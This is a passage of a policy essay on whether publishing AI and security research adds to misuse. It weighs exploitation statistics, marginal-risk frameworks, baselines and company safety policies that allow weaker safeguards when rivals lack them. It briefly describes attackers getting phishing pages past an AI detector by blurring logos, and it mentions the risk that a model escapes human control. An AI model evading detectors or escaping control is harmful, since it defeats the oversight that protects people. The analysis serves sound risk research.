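| First evidence of an attack | Flaws | Share |
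|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| Within the next month | 75 | 15% |
| One month to a year after publication | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after publication | 148 | 30% |

For almost a quarter of these flaws, some attacker probably knew of the flaw without needing the announcement. This is unusually direct evidence of possession, and it shows that some attackers research software themselves or buy research from people who do. The figure can't be applied to flaws in general, however. Software makers often learn of a flaw because somebody has already used it in an attack, which pushes the figure up. Some attacks on the day of publication may also have come a few hours after the announcement.

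The median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers seem to be getting faster, but the median covers only the flaws they used, and they ignore most published flaws. VulnCheck counted about 1.4 newly attacked flaws for every 100 newly published. The number of newly published flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly attacked flaws rose by only 10%. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Evidently, a shortage of published flaws had not been limiting attackers, though they may yet use some of the new ones.

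Attackers have so far used flaws that AI helped to find at about the same rate as other flaws. They used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. VulnCheck got the total by combining a list from researchers at Berkeley with its own list of flaws credited to Anthropic. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The lists contain only disclosed flaws, so the count is evidence of how attackers respond to disclosure, but it doesn't cover flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

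A working demonstration usually doesn't lead to an attack either. VulnCheck (2026) also reported that researchers published much more demonstration code in 2025 than in 2024, yet attackers used 1% of vulnerabilities.

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2022) starts from the fact that writing a reliable attack takes a lot of work, while reusing it takes little. The model predicts that people who attack large numbers of machines will be slow to exploit new flaws, will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and will keep using an attack that works. A large set of records from real attacks fitted these predictions. The model doesn't cover spies pursuing one valuable target, who may think a new attack is worth the work.

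Attackers have made even less obvious use of research on attacking AI systems. Academics have published many ways to fool a model by calculating a gradient, which indicates how to change an image or a piece of text slightly so that the model misjudges it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use much simpler tactics. In one of their cases, criminals got fake login pages past a commercial detector with tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

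Part of the reason may be that academic attacks are hard to use outside a laboratory. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that researchers often assume attackers have information about a system that they would rarely have in practice. A method that requires inside details of a bank's fraud detector is little use to a criminal who can't get them, however clearly the paper explains it.

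The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, reportedly used published material. One of its chemists is said to have got the idea for making a different nerve agent from an article in a chemistry magazine. The article was useless to almost every other reader, but the cult could act on it because it had trained chemists, its own laboratory and a great deal of money. A chemist with that training might well have found the same information in a library. The article may have mattered mainly because it drew the cult's attention to the possibility, as American worries about bioterrorism reportedly did for al-Qaeda.

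### Attackers who leave no record

Each observer sees only some of the attackers. Anthropic can study people who use Claude, and Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or another provider to avoid being watched.

Counts of attacked flaws also depend on who is looking. The first reports of attacks in VulnCheck's list came from 79 sources. Patchstack, a company that protects WordPress websites, was the first to report attacks on 70 of the 495 flaws. The decoy computers that VulnCheck runs to attract attackers recorded attacks on only 61. Attacks on a flaw in specialised factory equipment, which few security companies monitor, could go unreported for years.

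Government agencies have a wider view. According to *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (NCSC, 2026), the NCSC's assessors combine classified intelligence with information from industry, academic work and public sources. But outsiders can't check the classified part, and governments often withhold the details that matter most here. The British prime minister said on 30 November 2026 that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the government had identified neither the attackers nor their tools.

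Capable states are probably the hardest to see. The NCSC described the new frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so its evidence of a rise comes from attackers who made little effort to hide. Suppose investigators recognise the use of AI in 40% of the criminal attacks that involve it, but in only 5% of the state operations that do. If there were 100 such attacks and 20 such operations, the public record would contain 40 criminal attacks and one state operation, a ratio of 40 to one when the real ratio was five to one. States are a large part of the problem. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the head of the NCSC attributes three-quarters of attacks on the country's infrastructure to them.

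Even a complete record of attacks would show only what attackers had used. An intelligence service may keep a flaw secret for years, as the private group in RAND's study did, because every use risks revealing it. A criminal may know a sophisticated technique but not use it while leaked passwords still work. Observed methods are therefore a minimum estimate of what attackers know, and they partly reflect how weak victims' defences are.

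The record contains the least evidence about the most serious kinds of misuse. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, said the agency was tracking the possibility of rogue actors using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* mentions no actual cases. There may have been none, or MI6 may have reasons not to describe them.

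### Little effect or a late effect

Publication seems to add very little to misuse by a typical criminal in the months after a typical paper. Attackers ignore nearly all published flaws and rarely use academic attacks on AI, and their most successful recent methods involve guessing passwords quickly.

But the same evidence also fits another explanation, that attackers wait until somebody turns research into an easy-to-use tool. Nearly a third of the flaws in VulnCheck's list were more than a year old when the first evidence of an attack appeared. An early NCSC forecast predicted that criminal and commercial markets would turn AI capabilities into products, so attackers could get them without developing them. The frameworks followed a similar path, except that they were free. In 2023, academic researchers published PentestGPT, a program that used a language model to guide security tests. The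 marked rise the NCSC reported began about three years later, and UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says it coincided with the appearance of free tools such as Artex and Cairn.

That timing suggests that the tools caused the rise, but doesn't prove it. Capable open-weight models became cheaper over the same period, and a framework is of little use without a good model. There is also no evidence that the developers of Artex needed PentestGPT. Several groups had the idea of connecting language models to hacking software, so withholding any one paper in 2023 would probably have made little difference to attacks in 2026.

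The delayed effect is the better explanation for people who depend on tools that others make, and they far outnumber attackers who do research. It implies that a polished free tool helps attackers more than the paper behind it, because far more people can use the tool. The delay also gives defenders more time to prepare after the paper is published, provided they notice what is coming. Neither explanation is much help in understanding capable states, which can build their own tools and are better at hiding them.

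A long delay between research and attack also makes it hard to judge the effect of a release by monitoring misuse afterwards. If criminals often take years to adopt an idea, OpenAI's nine months of monitoring for misuse of GPT-2 were too short to show whether criminals would use the research.

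## Whether "others will release it anyway" should count

Researchers who publish risky work often say that attackers would have had it anyway. They may mean that attackers would have discovered it themselves, or that another research group would have published it. People often conflate these claims, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should consider what attackers could discover and ignore what other researchers would publish. They think researchers should also ignore the claim that a paper adds little to the existing literature, and should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

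Shevlane and Dafoe don't defend this rule at length, but the reasoning is probably as follows. A foreign intelligence agency's ability to work out a method depends on its own staff and computers, which a university laboratory can't change. But people at other laboratories face the same decision about publishing, and may be justifying publication in the same way. If every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, the prediction comes true only because they all acted on it.

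### Ten groups with the same method

Suppose ten groups have each developed the same method for cloning voices. The following numbers are invented, with harm and benefit in the same units:

- If nobody publishes, some attackers discover the method themselves and do 20 units of harm.
- One publication raises the harm to 100 units.
- Each further publication adds 1 unit, because it reaches a few more people or explains the method slightly better.
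- Each publication also brings 3 units of benefit to other researchers and users.

Each group expects the other nine to publish, so it calculates that its own paper would raise the harm from 108 units to 109 and bring 3 units of benefit. All ten groups make this calculation and publish. Together they add 89 units of harm to the 20 that attackers would have done anyway, and produce 30 units of benefit. But each group counts only 1 unit of harm as its own, for a total of 10. No group counts the other 79, which come from the method being public at all.

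The best decision in this example still depends on what attackers could discover for themselves. If they would have done 90 units of harm without any publication, the ten papers would add only 19, less than the benefit of 30, and the field as a whole would do best to publish. Asking Shevlane and Dafoe's question therefore doesn't always lead to secrecy.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in law. In its hypothetical example, a worker becomes ill after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same disease. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

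### When other groups will not follow

One objection is that a group controls only its own paper. If nine rivals will publish regardless, a group that withholds its paper gives up 3 units of benefit to prevent 1 unit of harm.

This is correct if the other publications are certain, but they rarely are. If all nine rivals withheld the method, the tenth group's paper would raise the harm from 20 to 100. Let Q be the chance that all nine withhold it. The expected harm from publishing is then

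80 × Q + 1 × (1 − Q) = 1 + 79Q.

This exceeds the benefit of 3 whenever Q is above about 2.5%. If the rivals decide independently, each needs to be only about two-thirds likely to withhold the method. So even a small chance that everyone else will hold back can justify restraint, provided that the first publication causes most of the harm.

The strength of the argument that "someone else will publish it" depends heavily on the number of rivals. If each rival is independently 50% likely to withhold the method, the chance that they all do is 25% with two rivals and 0.2% with nine. The argument is therefore much stronger for a technique that dozens of universities could discover than for one that only two or three companies are close to.

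Rivals also respond to each other. After OpenAI announced GPT-2, some laboratories held back similar models partly out of respect for its caution, while others cited models that were already public as a reason to release their own. When a group publishes because it expects others to, it makes publishing easier for them to justify.

Whether to count other groups' publications therefore depends on who is deciding. A bank should assume that somebody will publish a good voice-cloning method, and prepare for it. A government writing a rule for every developer shouldn't assume that developers will behave as they would without the rule. A single research group has to predict what its rivals will do, but its own decision may influence them. Shevlane and Dafoe advise ignoring rivals completely, which seems too strict for a group whose rivals are certain to publish. Their advice is still a useful precaution,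 because every group can use the excuse that others will publish anyway.

### Marginal risk and its six steps

The argument returned under another name when companies began to publish the weights of much larger models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging these releases by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond a baseline such as closed models or older technology like web search. For example, an open-weight model may give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but some of that information is already on the internet. A test of the model alone would count even that part as a danger of the release.

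Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the attack.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
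6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Much of this resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. The important difference is that the existing risk can include the effects of other developers' releases, which Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to leave out.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. They found six of the studies incomplete and concluded that research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk of open-weight models for most kinds of misuse. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

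They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had search tools and defenders could use the new models too. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open-weight models for this. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. People could adapt an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, where no company could refuse the request. Victims had already suffered clear harm.

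The judgement about software may already be out of date. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to tools and that improved models would not greatly change the balance between them and attackers. Models have since improved a great deal, but it is still unclear how much open-weight models help attackers find new flaws.

Evidence on biology has improved, but it doesn't settle the question either. The laboratory trial with novices was too small to rule out a large benefit from AI, and its comparison group had only the internet, so it could not measure what open-weight models add to closed ones. Other researchers have trained open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse, then compared them with existing open and closed models. This comes closer to measuring marginal risk, but it measures the models' capabilities, which people may not be able to use fully.

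*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and other models. Even a complete assessment would not determine whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and that it can't account for risks nobody has thought of.

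### How the baseline decides the answer

Marginal risk depends on what the developer compares the new model with. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen describe two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they were using.

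Suppose the chance of a certain kind of serious attack is 1% a year without modern AI. Five companies then release models one after another, and each release adds 2 percentage points. All five consider an increase of up to 3 points acceptable.

| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
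| Second | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 9% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |

All five releases are acceptable on a post-AI baseline, but only the first is acceptable on a pre-AI baseline. The later releases look even better if companies measure the increase as a proportion of the existing risk, because the first release tripled the risk whereas the fifth raised it by only 22%. Every company can report its own figures accurately while the total risk rises by 10 points.

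A pre-AI baseline has the opposite weakness. Suppose a sixth company wants to release a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. Attackers who have this model are still much more dangerous than they would be in a world without modern AI, so the company would have to withhold it, even though withholding it would protect nobody. The comparison also becomes more hypothetical every year, as fewer people work without AI.

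A developer therefore needs a post-AI baseline to tell whether a particular release changes anything, and a pre-AI baseline to tell whether the total risk has become too high. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest because, in the example, no company is responsible for more than 2 points, and none can take back weights that people have downloaded.

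Existing releases also differ from a rival's planned ones, which may be late, have better safeguards than expected or never happen. Once people have a model, another developer's decision cannot take it away from them, so it is reasonable to include it in the baseline. This is a reason to relax Shevlane and Dafoe's rule about existing literature, at least when the earlier publication already contains everything an attacker needs.

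### What company and EU rules allow

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reviewed companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks referred directly or indirectly to marginal risk relative to rivals' models.

| Company | What its framework allowed or considered in October 2025 |
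|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust its security if public models with similar abilities had weaker security |
| Meta | Counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
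| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that situation. OpenAI argued that a rival's release would limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

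OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, when it revised its *Preparedness Framework*. Before weakening its safeguards, the company would have to confirm rigorously that the rival's model was dangerous and lacked comparable safeguards, and that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they were stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism soon after the revision.

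Anthropic's position has changed more. Its first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version allowed loosening them in more ordinary circumstances. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy in February.

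The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet. It also promises to follow the industry-wide measures when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

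The two sets of measures can differ considerably. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect them well enough that even such a team would be unlikely to be able to steal a model or reliably bypass its safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

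Anthropic still uses something close to a pre-AI baseline to decide when a model has become this dangerous. It asks whether the model could replace scarce specialists whom a team would need if it had, for example, only the best models of 2023. A rival's release therefore doesn't make Anthropic's model count as less dangerous, but it can affect which safeguards Anthropic has promised.

People disagree about how large a change this is. The new policy describes the old one as a commitment to reduce Anthropic's risks to acceptable levels regardless of what others did. But the old policy contained the clause about lowering safeguards if a rival lacked them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the rewrite, notes that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A reader objected in a comment that the old policy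 had been presented as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI preferred honesty about these constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This would repeat the process in the ten-group example, but with commitments rather than papers. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it.

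The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, is less clear. According to Williams and colleagues, its sixth commitment, on security, appears to let companies compare their risks with those of open models. It is uncertain whether they may also do this for safety measures, which the fifth commitment covers. There is a good reason to treat the two differently, since protecting a model's weights from theft achieves little if a thief could download an equally capable model. But a popular chatbot's refusal to help with self-harm can protect its users whatever other models are available.

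### Does a rival's release justify weaker safeguards?

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies could reliably check the facts these clauses depend on. A company would have to establish that the rival's model was dangerous, that its safeguards were weaker and that lowering its own would not noticeably increase the total risk. Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to underestimate them.

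Even if a developer is right about what a rival will release, a second unsafe model can add to the danger. A would-be attacker may not know that the rival's model will help, or may struggle to set it up, especially when switching from a closed product to an open-weight model. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths to do things that neither could do alone.

The argument is much weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A determined attacker needs only one source of dangerous knowledge, so a second may add little. But if two chatbots sometimes give harmful advice to people in distress, more users means more people at risk. Each additional model also raises the chance that at least one escapes human control, a risk that OpenAI assesses under its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least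 one does is almost 2%.

Standards could also fall across the industry, either suddenly or gradually. One careless developer might give all its rivals permission to lower their safeguards, or each company might make a small reduction that looks acceptable by itself. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the other developer slows this process but doesn't prevent it. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be stricter. The main protection against such a large reduction is OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had kept that promise.

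Other industries compare risks too, but usually in a way that prevents this. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the new system is compared with good current practice, standards tend to stay the same or rise. A clause that refers to the rival with the weakest safeguards can lower them. Williams and colleagues write that a regulator would be unlikely to let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

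### For and against abandoning marginal risk

The best argument for marginal risk is that if attackers can download an equally dangerous model from somebody else, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and that some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt such models to languages that commercial developers neglect.

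But by the same reasoning, the benefits of release are also smaller, because the hospital can download the other model too. The case for release is therefore strongest when the new model is better for legitimate purposes but no better for dangerous ones. A model with much better Swahili might be an example.

Tse and colleagues propose basing the scrutiny of an open-weight release on how capable the model is compared with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would receive the most testing, and one well below them much less. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, developed the framework with Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in how strict the rules are. Using this comparison also risks overlooking the difference between what a closed model can do and what attackers can get from it. An open-weight model that only equals a closed one may give attackers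 much more help if the closed model refuses dangerous requests. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a closed model's safeguards always work.

A developer can also reduce the risk of a mistake by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI, citing possible misuse, first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up, and recommend that developers periodically review the total.

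The AI researcher David Scott Krueger rejects the concept of marginal risk in the essay *Marginal risk is BS*. Krueger compares relying on it to running a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That risk would still be unacceptable if another laboratory were equally careless. Krueger also argues that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks, and that relying on marginal risk makes it normal not to. Developers can make any increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps, and ten companies that each add 1% in a month together add 10%.

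The points about small steps and many companies are sound, and they describe the same problem as the five releases. The laboratory comparison is less convincing as an objection to marginal risk. Two laboratories can each start a pandemic, so the second adds almost another percentage point, which a correct estimate of its marginal risk would include. Publishing a method that is already public is different because attackers don't need to learn it twice. Williams and colleagues also note that people in biosecurity sometimes do consider the additional risk fairly small when one more laboratory works with a virus that several already handle, though such work is strictly regulated.

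One reader replied that nobody justifies building advanced AI by saying it adds only a little risk, and that developers build it because they believe their involvement improves the chances of a good outcome. This fairly describes part of Anthropic's argument, which concerns both what rivals will do and preserving its own ability to do safety research. Krueger answered that the essay was about how marginal risk, an accepted concept in AI policy, is used to justify unacceptable risks, not about any particular person's reasons.

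Another reader challenged Krueger's estimate that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be between a third and a tenth of the total. In the reader's example, each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first to do so has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points, although a single developer would create a 72% risk. Krueger accepted that the original estimate was too simple, and added that the risks are also related because developers use similar technology. But the reader's figures make marginal risk look worse as a test of whether to proceed, because each developer could truthfully say that it added very little, even though together they created a nearly 90% chance of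 killing everyone.
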